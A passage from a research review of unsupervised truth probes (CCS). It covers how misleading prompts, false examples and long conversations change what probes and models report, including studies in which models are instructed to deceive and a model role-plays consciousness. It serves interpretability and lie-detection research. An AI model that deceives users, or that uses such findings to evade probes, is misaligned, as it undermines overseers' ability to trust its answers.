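On clean prompts, CCS and the model disagreed on 24% of questions. Nandi and colleagues reported that CCS was right in 51% of those cases, which is about chance. The table implies a lower figure, about 42%, because the model was more accurate than CCS on clean prompts. Disagreement is therefore little help in identifying which of them is wrong unless there is already reason to think the prompt is misleading.

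Suppose that 900 of 1,000 questions have clean prompts and 100 have the Ask Prefix. At the reported rates, CCS and the model would disagree on 216 of the clean questions and 70 of the prefixed ones. The model would be wrong in about 110 of those 216 cases and 60 of those 70, so it would be wrong in only 59% of all the disagreements. Most of the remaining disagreements would be on clean questions that the probe gets wrong.

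A user who puts the same kind of prompt before many questions could learn more from how often the probe and the model disagree, which can be measured without labels. A rise from 24% to 70% shows that something has changed, but not whether the model or the probe has become unreliable. Checking for disagreement also misses any falsehood on which the two agree. With the Incorrect Prefix on DeBERTa, CCS and the model were each wrong on more than 69% of questions, so they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 38%.

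Agreement can still help on ordinary prompts. In the table, UnifiedQA was right on 71 (93%) of the 76 clean questions where CCS agreed with its answer. *Filtering Out Unreliable Language Model Outputs Using Contrast-Consistent Search*, a Stanford course project by Byun and Baker, used agreement to select reliable answers from a RoBERTa model. On film reviews, this kept 89% of the answers at 90% accuracy, although CCS was already 87.5% accurate without any selection. Selecting by the size of the gap between the two CCS probabilities worked better, keeping 29% of the answers at 99% accuracy, compared with 8% for the best method that used only the model's outputs. Byun and Baker did not test misleading prompts, so their results don't show whether either signal would work on them.

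### What each prompt measures

A model that gives the wrong label when asked "What is the incorrect answer?" has followed the request, and its answer counts as an error only because the scoring uses the original labels. If UnifiedQA had recognised the right label as often as on clean prompts and then always given the other one, its accuracy would have fallen from 85% to 15%. Its actual accuracy of 27% is compatible with a model that usually complied. The experiment is evidence about how a probe behaves when a model follows an instruction, not when a model tries to deceive someone.

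The Ask prompts also make it less clear what a truth probe should report. For example, a favourable film review might be followed by "What is the incorrect answer?" and then "negative". Read literally, the completed text is correct, because "negative" is the incorrect label for the review. A probe that judged the whole text would therefore reverse its answers and score badly against the original labels. CCS scored 80% because it still classified by whether the label fits the review. This is useful to someone who wants the answer to the original question, but the high score depends on CCS being insensitive to the added request as well as sensitive to truth.

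Models also differ in how far they follow such requests. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told several newer models to be deceptive and to assess factual statements incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 97% under a neutral instruction to 10%. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 98% to 60%, and Mistral-7B only from 96% to 92%. The same instruction would therefore test a probe severely on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but hardly at all on Mistral-7B. An accuracy near 50% is hard to interpret, because a model could reach it by complying half the time, by guessing, or by giving the same answer to every statement.

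The Incorrect Prefix instead mentions the wrong answer in a true sentence, such as 'One of the following choices is "negative"', without claiming that this answer is right. This can still make the model more likely to repeat it. The Correct Prefix, used for comparison, has the same form but mentions the right answer. Nandi and colleagues found that it pushed models towards the right answer, so mentioning an answer was enough to influence them in either direction. They likened the effect to a result from earlier work on reading comprehension, in which a wrong answer mentioned in a suitable context drew models away from the right one.

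Neither kind of prompt gives the model false information about the subject of the question. So although the follow-up lowered accuracy much more than the 2022 experiment did, it did not test whether a probe still recovers the truth when a prompt contains a false claim that the model might accept.

### Whether the probe ignores the added text

Nandi and colleagues suggested that CCS is fairly robust because the probe uses the part of the representation that most resembles its training data. On this view, the added sentence affects the model's output but not the probe's.

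A linear probe cannot skip over a sentence, because it receives one activation vector that the network has computed from the whole text. It can only be insensitive to the change that the sentence makes in that vector. CCS answers "yes" when the yes version of a question has a higher score than the no version:

θ · φ̃(x⁺) > θ · φ̃(x⁻)

If the added sentence changes the two vectors by δ⁺ and δ⁻, the gap between their scores changes by θ · (δ⁺ − δ⁻). Suppose the yes version leads by 2. If the sentence raises both scores by 5, the lead and the answer stay the same. If it raises the yes version's score by 1 and the no version's by 5, the no version leads by 2 and the answer reverses. Saying that the probe "ignores" the added text means only that the text affects both versions about equally along the probe's direction.

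The Incorrect Prefix can mislead the probe more than a fixed sentence can, because it mentions one of the two answers. Only one member of each contrast pair then repeats the mentioned word. That word is always the wrong answer, so any effect of repetition along the probe's direction shifts every question the same way relative to the truth. A large effect of this kind would explain DeBERTa's results. The Ask prompts create this difference within a pair only if the network also infers which answer the prompt requests.

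Other experiments suggest that truth probes do not generally ignore surrounding text. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) trained probes on statements without supporting context, then added a premise, a sentence that supports or contradicts the statement. They tested two decoder-only models, Llama-2 and OLMo, using supervised probes and two similar unsupervised methods, CCS and contrast-consistent reflection. On school-level science questions with Llama-2-7b, a supervised probe gave statements an average probability of 0.50 without a premise, 0.78 after a supporting one and 0.24 after a contradicting one.

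A probe should respond to relevant evidence, but these probes also responded to irrelevant text. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the premise with an unrelated one or with random characters, the probability a probe assigned to the statement often changed about as much as it had with the original premise. This change may still be small for contrast-consistent reflection, because relevant premises changed its average probability by only about five points. The supervised probe's probabilities changed more. Training the probes on text with premises made them less sensitive to irrelevant text, but they still responded to it.

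In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared the vector that separates true from false statements with and without added context. They found that the context changed the vector's direction and length in consistent ways that depended on the layer. A probe trained on clean prompts keeps its original direction, so it can lose accuracy even if the altered activations still separate true from false statements along a new direction.

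The idea may still describe UnifiedQA with the Ask Prefix, where CCS accuracy hardly changed. One could test it by measuring, at each layer, how each added sentence moves the activations along the probe's direction. Nandi and colleagues proposed studying these changes and testing intermediate layers in future work.

### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the four-prompt test, either on the original models or on any released from 2024 to 2026. A repeat would also need a setting where CCS works well on clean prompts. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reported that, without misleading prompts, CCS reached 67% accuracy on mathematics problems, 63% on questions that invite common misconceptions and 53% on judgements of which reply to a request is better. These are the best figures across layers and both orientations.

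Canavan and colleagues ran the closest unsupervised test on a newer model, applying CCS and the principal-component method to Llama 3.1 8B. They paired each mathematics problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, then added a statement that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points for most of the methods they tested, which included prompting as well as probes. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions generally lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

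This test differs from the follow-up in two ways. Canavan and colleagues trained the unsupervised probes on the altered prompts, so the probes could learn to detect the character's agreement instead of correctness. The character was also right half the time, so a method that always followed the character would score about 50%, while one that always followed the Incorrect Prefix would score zero. The experiment shows that an opinion in the prompt can disrupt these methods on a 2024 model, but it doesn't show how a probe trained on clean prompts would have performed.

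Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, applied a fixed probe to altered prompts on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, though the probe was supervised. The model's instructions gave it a secret value of 0 or 1 and told it to deceive anyone who claimed to be a rival. Jayabahu trained the probe only on conversations with an ally, where the model was supposed to answer truthfully, and tested it on conversations with a rival. The probe trained under one wording of the instruction to deceive had an AUROC between 0.875 and 1.000 under fourteen other wordings.

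When Jayabahu instead trained a new probe on the ally conversations for each wording, the AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For one wording, the new probe and the original were both perfectly accurate on held-out ally conversations, yet they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations. Perfect accuracy on honest prompts therefore did not determine whether a probe would follow the secret value or its opposite when the model was supposed to lie. He adds that the high scores may come from a copy of the value retained from the prompt, since the model did not have to work it out. The choice of probe may also matter for UnifiedQA's 80% with the Ask Prefix, because another CCS probe with the same accuracy on clean prompts might have scored lower with the prefix.

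## What false examples and false context do inside the network

A probe that reads a model's middle layers can stay correct when the output is wrong, if those layers compute the right answer and later layers override it. If the false text changes how the middle layers represent the question, the probe will also be wrong. Researchers have found evidence of both, and which one occurs seems to depend on the kind of false text.

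### What a model learns from examples in its prompt

Wrongly labelled examples often do little harm. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, ranging from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets. The prompts contained sixteen worked examples before each test question. Replacing the examples' labels with random ones lowered performance by at most about five points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

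Even examples with only wrong labels were better than no examples. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement it got from correctly labelled examples. Wrong labels hurt it more on classification tasks, where it lost nearly ten points when every label was wrong.

Other features of the examples often mattered more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J did worse with such examples than with none. When Min and colleagues used random English words as labels, scores fell by 5 to 16 points for models that predicted the label directly.

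The absurd questions and answers in the 2022 experiment differed from the test questions in both text and labels. That difference could explain UnifiedQA's lower accuracy even if the model wasn't imitating wrong answers. Examples from the same task with consistently wrong labels are a better test of imitation.

### Reading answers from intermediate layers

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, ran such a test on eleven decoder-only models with up to 20 billion parameters. They used fourteen datasets on sentiment, hate speech, news topics, paraphrase and inference, and put up to forty examples from the same dataset before each question. In the false version, they shifted all the labels consistently. For example, every sports article might be labeled "business" and every business article "science".

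With forty examples in the prompt, GPT-J's calibrated accuracy was 28 points lower with shifted labels than with correct ones. It was 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower when half the labels were correct.

GPT-J was imitating the examples, not just becoming less accurate. On tasks with more than two labels, a general loss of accuracy should spread errors across all the wrong labels. Instead, GPT-J increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples had paired with the input's true class, about twice as often after forty examples as with none. This is clearer evidence of imitation than the numbers among UnifiedQA's likely replies in the 2022 experiment.

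To see where the imitation arose, Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens, a form of early exit that needs no trained probe. A language model normally turns its last activations into a score for each token by normalising them and multiplying them by an output matrix, W_U. The logit lens applies the same step to the activations after an earlier layer ℓ:

scores at layer ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

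Here h_ℓ is the activation vector at the position where the model is about to answer. The logit lens is stricter than a probe because it finds the right answer only if the activations hold it in the form that the output step uses. A linear probe could therefore also be accurate at a layer where the logit lens is accurate, and where the logit lens is inaccurate, the information may still be present in another form.

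In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and false examples, but it diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues called a critical layer. After that layer, accuracy kept improving with correct examples and declined with false ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the divergence came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It came at about layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B.

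The researchers called the later decline overthinking because stopping the computation early improved the answers. They also tested which components caused it. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. The table gives three models' average accuracies, in percent, after the researchers removed all the late layers, only their attention heads or only their MLPs. "Late" means after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX.

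| Model and examples | Full model | No late layers | No late heads | No late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, false | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL, correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-J, false | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J, correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, false | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

Removing GPT-J's late layers raised its accuracy on prompts with false examples by about ten points and lowered its accuracy on prompts with correct examples by only 1.5 points. This narrowed the gap between the two from 28 points to 16, so most of the damage was already measurable with the logit lens at layer 16. Stopping earlier would narrow the gap further, but it would also lose some right answers, because accuracy with correct examples tends to rise with depth.

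GPT-J gained the most of the three models. The gain was under three points for GPT2-XL and under one point for GPT-NeoX, where the standard error was about 1.5. These figures use one fixed cut-off per model, and the broader pattern was more consistent. For example, on all fourteen datasets, Llama-2-7B was more accurate after 19 layers than after its final layer.

Some of the gain may be unrelated to false examples, because stopping at the critical layer often improved accuracy with correct examples too. The effect also depended on the prompt's wording. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, accuracy with false examples rose and then fell for ten of the fifteen prompt formats.

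The accuracy of the middle layers' answers seems to depend on what the labels ordinarily mean. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on SST-2, the intermediate answers after false examples were no better than chance. A network can relate a favourable review to the word "positive" without any examples, but it needs examples to relate the review to "A".

### Attention heads that copy false labels

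In GPT-J, removing the late attention heads helped about as much as removing the late layers entirely. Halawi and colleagues therefore looked for individual heads that find earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. They called these false induction heads.

They searched with a toy task in which the model sorts words into plants, sports and animals. Suppose the examples label every vegetable "sport" and the test word is "beet". A head that copies false labels should attend to the word "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". The researchers scored each head by the attention it paid to labels in the examples:

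score = attention to labels of same-class examples − (attention to labels of other examples) ÷ (number of labels − 1)

If a head puts 60% of its attention on the labels of the other vegetables and 20% on the labels of the animals and sports, its score is 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. These scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers.

The researchers then set the outputs of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of its total, to zero. On average across the fourteen datasets, this reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false examples by 38.9%, while accuracy with correct examples fell by about 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped. The reduction was smaller for other misleading prompts, at 31% for random labels and 15% for half-correct labels.

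On the toy task, the five heads raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while sets of random heads averaged close to zero. The researchers had chosen the heads using only the toy task, so the improvement on the other datasets suggests that the same heads copy labels in many tasks. But most of the gap remained, perhaps because other components contribute to it or because setting heads to zero itself disturbs the later layers.

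A study of supervised probes gives similar evidence. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple factual statements, using activations from layer 12 (counting from zero) of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the probes on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The probes did almost equally well whether all five examples before the question were correct or the last three were wrong. However, the comparison covers only the probes, not the model's own answers, and three wrong examples out of five may not have misled the model much.

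If later components copy the false labels, a probe should be more robust when it reads activations further from the output. CCS was more robust on UnifiedQA's encoder than on its decoder, which is consistent with this. But the logit lens results concern layers within a decoder, and they don't show that an unsupervised probe would find the right answer in those layers.

### Right answers inside wrong outputs

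A false claim in a question can also lead a model to answer wrongly while the right answer remains readable in its activations. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied this in Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained mainly on Italian and English text. They presented a falsehood about each of 25 facts in five ways, making 125 prompts. The model answered 29 wrongly, and the right answer was readable in 25 of those cases.

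Davide and Collovà counted an answer as "readable" if its token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens, out of a vocabulary of 51,200, in at least one of layers 19 to 29 of the model's 32. This definition is broad, and the right answer ranked first in only five cases. They scored tokens with a Jacobian lens, which is like the logit lens but adds a matrix that approximates the effect of the remaining layers. With the ordinary logit lens, the number of readable answers fell from 25 to 21.

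A name can reach the top ten just because it is associated with the subject. One prompt is a question about the population of London, "capital of France". The words "capital of France" could raise the score of "Paris" even if nothing in the network represents the premise as false. On a question about the *Mona Lisa*, the lens also returned the names of competing painters. The study gives no false-positive rate for the lens, so we don't know how often a plausible wrong name would pass the same test.

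The 25 cases also come mostly from one kind of prompt. Eighteen are from questions that presuppose the falsehood and ask about something else, as the London question does. The other four framings state the falsehood more openly and then ask for the truth. They produced 11 errors in 100 prompts, and the right answer was readable in seven of those 11.

Davide and Collovà obtained stronger evidence by changing the activations. For each of the 25 prompts, they removed the direction associated with the false name from layers 19 to 29 and had the model answer again. Human annotators, who did not know which change had produced each answer, judged that this corrected 11 of the 25 answers. It also made three worse. Removing a random direction corrected none. The model could therefore often use the right name once the false one was suppressed, which the right name's rank alone could not show.

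They also trained a supervised probe to distinguish true premises from false ones. Its accuracy peaked at 77% at layer 10 and was about 61% in layers 19 to 29. Removing the probe's direction from these later layers corrected none of the 25 answers. A probe can therefore detect falsehood along a direction that has little influence on what the model writes. But the researchers removed the direction where the probe was least accurate, so the result is weaker evidence about whether the model uses the signal at layer 10.

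### False premises and the truth direction

If false text affects only the later stages of the computation, there should be a layer where a probe is accurate and the text has no effect on the probe's output. Schouten and colleagues found no such layer in Llama-2-7b. In every layer where a probe did better than chance, the premises influenced its output.

Their science questions came with true premises, such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", and one version of the prompt falsely stated that each premise was incorrect. The table shows the average probability of right and wrong answers, from CCS probes and from the model's own output, with the premises affirmed and denied.

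| Method | Affirmed: right answer | Affirmed: wrong answer | Denied: right answer | Denied: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| CCS trained without premises, layer 19 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| CCS trained with premises, layer 14 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| CCS trained with premises, layer 28 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

When the prompt denied the premises, the probability gap between right and wrong answers in the model's output shrank from 0.23 to 0.03. The CCS probes were affected similarly. At layer 14, near the middle of the network, the gap for the probe trained with premises shrank from 0.72 to 0.08. Right answers still had slightly higher probabilities on average, but reading an intermediate layer gave little protection against the false information.

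Part of the collapse may occur because a denied premise doesn't give the model what it needs to answer, as an affirmed one often does. The published averages for prompts without premises combine right and wrong answers, so they cannot show whether the denials made the probes worse than no context would have.

Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the truth direction when it processes context. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13b, they shifted the activations of an affirmed premise towards "false". This lowered the probability that a probe assigned to a conclusion supported by the premise by up to about ten percentage points. The effect was larger with directions found by contrast-consistent reflection, which is unsupervised, or by a supervised method based on average activations than with the direction found by logistic regression. This suggests that how the network represents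 the truth of the context influences how it represents later statements, and that this can happen well before the output.

### Truth directions that reverse during a conversation

The clearest case of context reversing a truth probe comes from a study of longer conversations, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google. They asked it yes-or-no questions and trained a supervised probe on its activations at the word "Yes" or "No". For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one, then added up the differences. The total is positive if the probe scores true answers higher on average, and negative if it scores false answers higher.

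In one experiment, the prompt opened with a statement that it was "opposite day" and an instruction to reverse answers. Two examples followed, including a false claim that the Earth is larger than the sun. A probe trained without this prompt separated true and false answers well at the start, but much less clearly after the instruction. After the examples, it ranked the false answers above the true ones.

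This could mean that the probe had learned to recognise the expected reply instead of the true one, since the two are the same without the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, using the true answers as labels in both cases. This gave them a direction that tracked the truth whether or not the model was supposed to reverse its answers, so the prompt had not erased the truth from the activations.

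They then tested the new probe on two conversations that someone else had written, replayed as if Gemma had taken part. The model discusses its own consciousness in one, and in the other it describes the spiritual power of chakras and finally declares itself a god. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Gemma's answers, with a dash where the researchers did not report a figure.

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
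|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The probe followed the same broad pattern. It still separated true and false answers to general questions, but it reversed on questions about the subject of each conversation. The test favoured the probe, because the researchers had chosen a layer where it handled general questions well in all the contexts, including these conversations. The reversal also appeared when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation.

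The "true" answers about consciousness are open to dispute. For example, the study counts it as true that the model has no subjective experience. The chakras conversation partly addresses this problem because its questions have less ambiguous answers. The model's accuracy in that conversation fell to zero.

Lampinen and colleagues found that the reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as a probe could reliably separate true from false answers, and continued through the middle and later layers.

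The unsupervised probe, CCS, did worse than the supervised one. It usually labelled questions better than chance without context, but usually did worse than chance on questions related to a long conversation. In those conversations it was also unreliable on general facts, which the supervised probe still handled correctly. Training on clean prompts without labels therefore did not prevent the reversal.

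### How both findings can hold

If later layers override the right answer, a probe on the middle layers still scores that answer higher, even though the model is more likely to output the wrong one. If the context changes how the model represents the answers, the probe can also score the wrong answer higher. This can happen even when another direction still separates right answers from wrong ones, as it does when the context says it is opposite day.

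Differences in depth don't fully explain why the findings differ. GPT-J's critical layer lies nearly halfway through the network, and Gemma's reversal began about a third of the way through. If Gemma had followed GPT-J's pattern, a probe should have stayed accurate for several layers after it first became accurate, but it didn't. The studies also used activations from different positions. Halawi and colleagues used those just before an answer, while Lampinen and colleagues used those of the answer itself, which may also represent whether the reply fits the conversation. Position can't fully explain the difference either, since Bao and colleagues used activations after a proposed answer and found that false examples had little effect.

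Longer misleading contexts did not always have a larger effect. More false examples made GPT-J's answers worse, but the opposite-day prompt reversed a probe with only three short exchanges. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which was requested to be ten pages long, hardly changed the probe's scores. A story about a language model that becomes conscious had somewhat more effect, though much less than the conversations.

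The kind of context seems more important. In the stories, the user asks for fiction, so the model's false claims are clearly part of a story. In the conversations, the model's earlier replies make the false claims in its own voice. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the change to role-playing rather than a lasting change in the model's knowledge. They support this with a scripted argument in which one copy of a model claims to be conscious and another denies it. The probe's scores moved back and forth as Gemma took each side, and a change in knowledge would be unlikely to reverse so quickly.

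When a prompt offers a premise as information, such as a statement that a fact is incorrect, a representation of truth should perhaps change. But irrelevant premises also changed the outputs of Schouten and colleagues' probes, so some of the change was not a reasonable response to evidence.

False examples may leave the right answer in the middle layers because the network uses it to produce the wrong one. To imitate a prompt that calls every favourable review "negative", a network can first recognise that the review is favourable and then apply the wrong label. A conversation in which the model claims to be conscious does not require the network to work out the right answer first, since the false answer follows directly from the role. This explanation fits the results for GPT-J and Gemma, but nobody has tested it on both kinds of context in the same model.

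Gemma's representations changed most in the 27-billion-parameter version, somewhat less in the 12-billion one, and very little in the 4-billion one. Lampinen and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence, including work by Wei and colleagues from 2023, that larger models learn more readily from their context. But Halawi and colleagues found overthinking in models of every size they tested, from 410 million to 20 billion parameters, so small models can also follow false examples.

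A direct comparison would test false examples and false context on the same model and, at every layer, apply the logit lens, a probe trained on clean prompts, and a new supervised probe trained on the altered prompts. If the clean probe stayed right while the output went wrong, the later layers would be overriding the answer. If only the new probe were right, the truth would still be present, but along a different direction. If both probes failed, the right answer might no longer be linearly encoded at that layer, in which case no linear probe could recover it there, however it was trained.

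## Why an unsupervised probe may follow the misleading material

If the right answer is still readable along some direction in a misled model's activations, a supervised probe can find that direction from labelled examples. CCS, an unsupervised probe, has no labels and relies instead on the fact that exactly one member of each contrast pair is true. Misleading prompts create other features that have the same property. For instance, exactly one member of each pair gives the answer that fits the false demonstrations in a prompt.

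### Any yes-or-no feature satisfies the loss

Let h(q) be any feature of a question q that equals either 1 or 0. It might be 1 when the true answer is "yes", when the examples in the prompt call for "yes", or when the model is about to output "yes". Now take a probe that outputs h for the yes version of the question and 1 − h for the no version:

p(x⁺) = h(q)  and  p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

Putting these values into the two parts of the CCS loss gives

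consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = [the smaller of h and 1 − h]² = 0

The confidence loss is zero because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The probe's averaged answer is ½ × [h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h, which is exactly the feature, and the probe has the lowest possible loss. Farquhar and colleagues proved this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*.

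Suppose a prompt contains a favourable film review and then the sentence "Alice thinks it is negative." A probe for the truth gives 1 to the version of the prompt ending in "positive" and 0 to the one ending in "negative". A probe for Alice's opinion does the reverse. Both have zero loss, so minimising the loss does not favour the truth probe.

A second theorem covers real probes, which end in a sigmoid and so never output exactly 0 or 1. Given any trained probe and any list of yes-or-no answers, we can replace both of the probe's probabilities with one minus their value wherever its answer differs from the list. This does to single pairs what reversing θ and b does to all of them, so the consistency loss and the symmetric version of the confidence loss stay the same. The altered probe gives every answer on the list, at the same loss as before.

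These theorems concern only the loss, so they don't show that a linear probe can read every such feature from the activations, or that training will find it. In a post about the same work, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues wrote that the case for CCS therefore becomes "an empirical claim about inductive biases". Inductive biases are whatever makes training reach some solutions more easily than others, including the choice of model, prompt and optimiser.

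A linear probe can fit almost any labelling of the training data, because GPT-J's activation vectors have 4,096 numbers and 600 contrast pairs supply only 1,200 vectors. Requiring the probe to be linear matters more on new questions, where the probe will work only if it has found something that the network represents in a regular way. The network could represent a character's opinion or its own coming answer as regularly as it represents the truth.

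### Whether truth is the easiest feature to find

One can accept the theorems and still expect CCS to find the truth, because truth may be the most prominent feature of the contrast pairs. The podcast host Daniel Filan made this argument to Vikrant Varma, one of the study's lead authors. Most of what a simple sentence conveys is its content, and whether that content is true affects what text is likely to come next, so representing truth should help a language model predict that text.

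Varma agreed that truth might be the most prominent feature of simple statements. He was less confident that this holds for texts involving people with their own views. If the context suggests a Republican speaker, for example, a model may represent both whether a claim is true and what a Republican would say about it. Both features satisfy the consistency condition, and it is unclear which will be more prominent.

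Results from random probes support the argument that unsupervised probes recover the truth on clean prompts. Roger's random, untrained probes averaged about 75% accuracy on some datasets that the models handled easily. Choosing the better sign for each probe explains little of this, since coin flips scored the same way on 400 test questions would average about 52%. The random directions must therefore have carried information about the right answers, which suggests that those answers accounted for much of the difference between contrast pairs.

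The same reasoning suggests that unsupervised probes may do worse on misleading prompts. If a character's opinion accounts for most of the difference between contrast pairs, a random direction will tend to pick up that opinion, and so will a method that looks for the direction of greatest variation.

Burns suggested in a companion essay that a model might represent only a few features that behave like truth, in which case researchers could check them one by one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. They also doubt that anyone could easily tell which feature represented the model's own knowledge.

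Neither side has counted these features, and one attempt to find them failed. Farquhar and colleagues built a dataset of claims associated with a political stance and with mistaken beliefs, hoping to show that CCS would find the beliefs of people who held that stance. The resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. The researchers could not rule out a bug, or that their model was too weak to detect the pattern. Most of them still thought their hypothesis was 90 to 95% likely to be right, though one put it at 75%.

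Levinstein and Herrmann reached a similar conclusion about CCS in *Still no lie detector for language models*. They found that its probes failed to generalise in very basic ways and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has identified truth.

### How the choice of sign can hide copied answers

When a question has only two options, a model that always gives the wrong one sorts statements into the same two groups as a model that always gives the right one, but with the labels swapped. If a prompt called for the wrong answer every time, an unsupervised probe trained on such prompts could find the correct grouping whether it had picked up the truth or the requested falsehood. Its answers would then be right or wrong depending entirely on its sign, which determines the group it labels true.

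Choosing the better sign can make a probe that copies the model's wrong answers look robust. UnifiedQA was right 27% of the time when asked for the incorrect answer. A probe that copied its answers would also score 27% if the experimenter had fixed the sign on clean prompts, but 73% if the experimenter chose the sign that scored better on the test questions.

The table shows how four studies chose the sign and whether a probe could score well by copying an output that is right 27% of the time.

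| Study | Sign chosen by | Could a copy score well? |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Higher accuracy on the test set | Yes, 73% |
| Farquhar and colleagues, most experiments | Higher accuracy against the true labels | Yes, 73% |
| Farquhar and colleagues, implicit opinion | Higher accuracy on topics where the character answers correctly | No, errors on the other topic remain visible |
| Canavan and colleagues | Higher AUROC | Yes, an AUROC of 0.73 for yes-or-no scores on balanced data |
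| Nandi and colleagues | Apparently, performance on clean prompts | No, 27% |

This makes the follow-up with stronger prompts more informative than it appears from its accuracies alone. The sign was evidently fixed, so a probe that copied the model's outputs would score 27% on UnifiedQA, 53 points below CCS's 80%. If the sign had instead been chosen to give the higher accuracy, the same probe would have scored 73%, only seven points below CCS.

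The rule for choosing the probe's sign matters less in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues and by Canavan and colleagues, because they mostly assigned the misleading opinion at random. A probe that follows a random opinion is right about half the time with either sign.

Someone using a probe on questions without known answers cannot choose its sign by test accuracy. They could fix the sign on easy, clean questions, but the direction may reverse when the context changes, as it did in Gemma's long conversations. They could also use the method Burns and colleagues suggested, which joins two statements with "and". Bashkansky et al. used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

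The "and" method can fail if the probe is following a character. Suppose A is true and B is false, but the character believes B and rejects A. A consistent character also rejects "A and B", so the probe groups the combined statement with A. The method then labels A's group false and treats the character's mistaken beliefs as the truth. The method would work for a character who simply reverses every answer. That character would accept "A and B", which is false, so the probe would group it with B and the method would correctly label B's group false. The method therefore finds the statements that a consistent set of beliefs accepts, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

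### A character's stated opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether unsupervised probes follow an opinion in the prompt. They used three of the 2022 datasets, which cover film reviews, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and article topics. They probed T5, both with and without finetuning to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, a decoder-only model with 70 billion parameters. They trained each kind of probe from 50 random starts and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss.

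The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave a review and Alice's opinion of it, which was randomly positive or negative. Finally, it asked "What do you think?" and gave one of the two answers. The researchers trained the probes on prompts like this, so the training data included Alice's opinion.

CCS, the top principal component and k-means (a standard method for grouping vectors) all predicted Alice's opinion accurately on Chinchilla but failed to identify the review's sentiment. CCS gave this result consistently across random starts. The result was similar in every layer that the researchers tested, so reading activations further from the output didn't help.

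Stating Alice's opinion once was also enough to make the probes on T5 follow it. With the instruction-tuned version, the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times, and even then only some CCS probes followed it.

The sentiment was still present in Chinchilla's activations. When the researchers plotted the activations along the three directions in which they varied most, the largest split followed Alice's opinion, and a smaller split within each half followed the sentiment. They reported that supervised probes worked well throughout, but they tested those probes on the same data used to train them, where a linear probe with many weights can score highly without learning anything general.

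The wording makes this a strong test of whether an opinion can distract a probe, but a less clear test of whether the probe finds what the model knows. A speaker in a world where everyone copies Alice might well answer "I think it is negative" about a favourable review. The study also did not compare the probes with the models' own answers. It therefore shows that a probe can find an opinion instead of the truth, but not how often this happens when the opinion has also misled the model.

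### How a linear probe can pick up the opinion

Alice's opinion appears in both members of a contrast pair. A direction that encoded only her opinion would give the two members similar scores, so the consistency loss would be high. The probe can follow Alice only if it uses a feature that differs between the members, such as whether the proposed answer matches hers.

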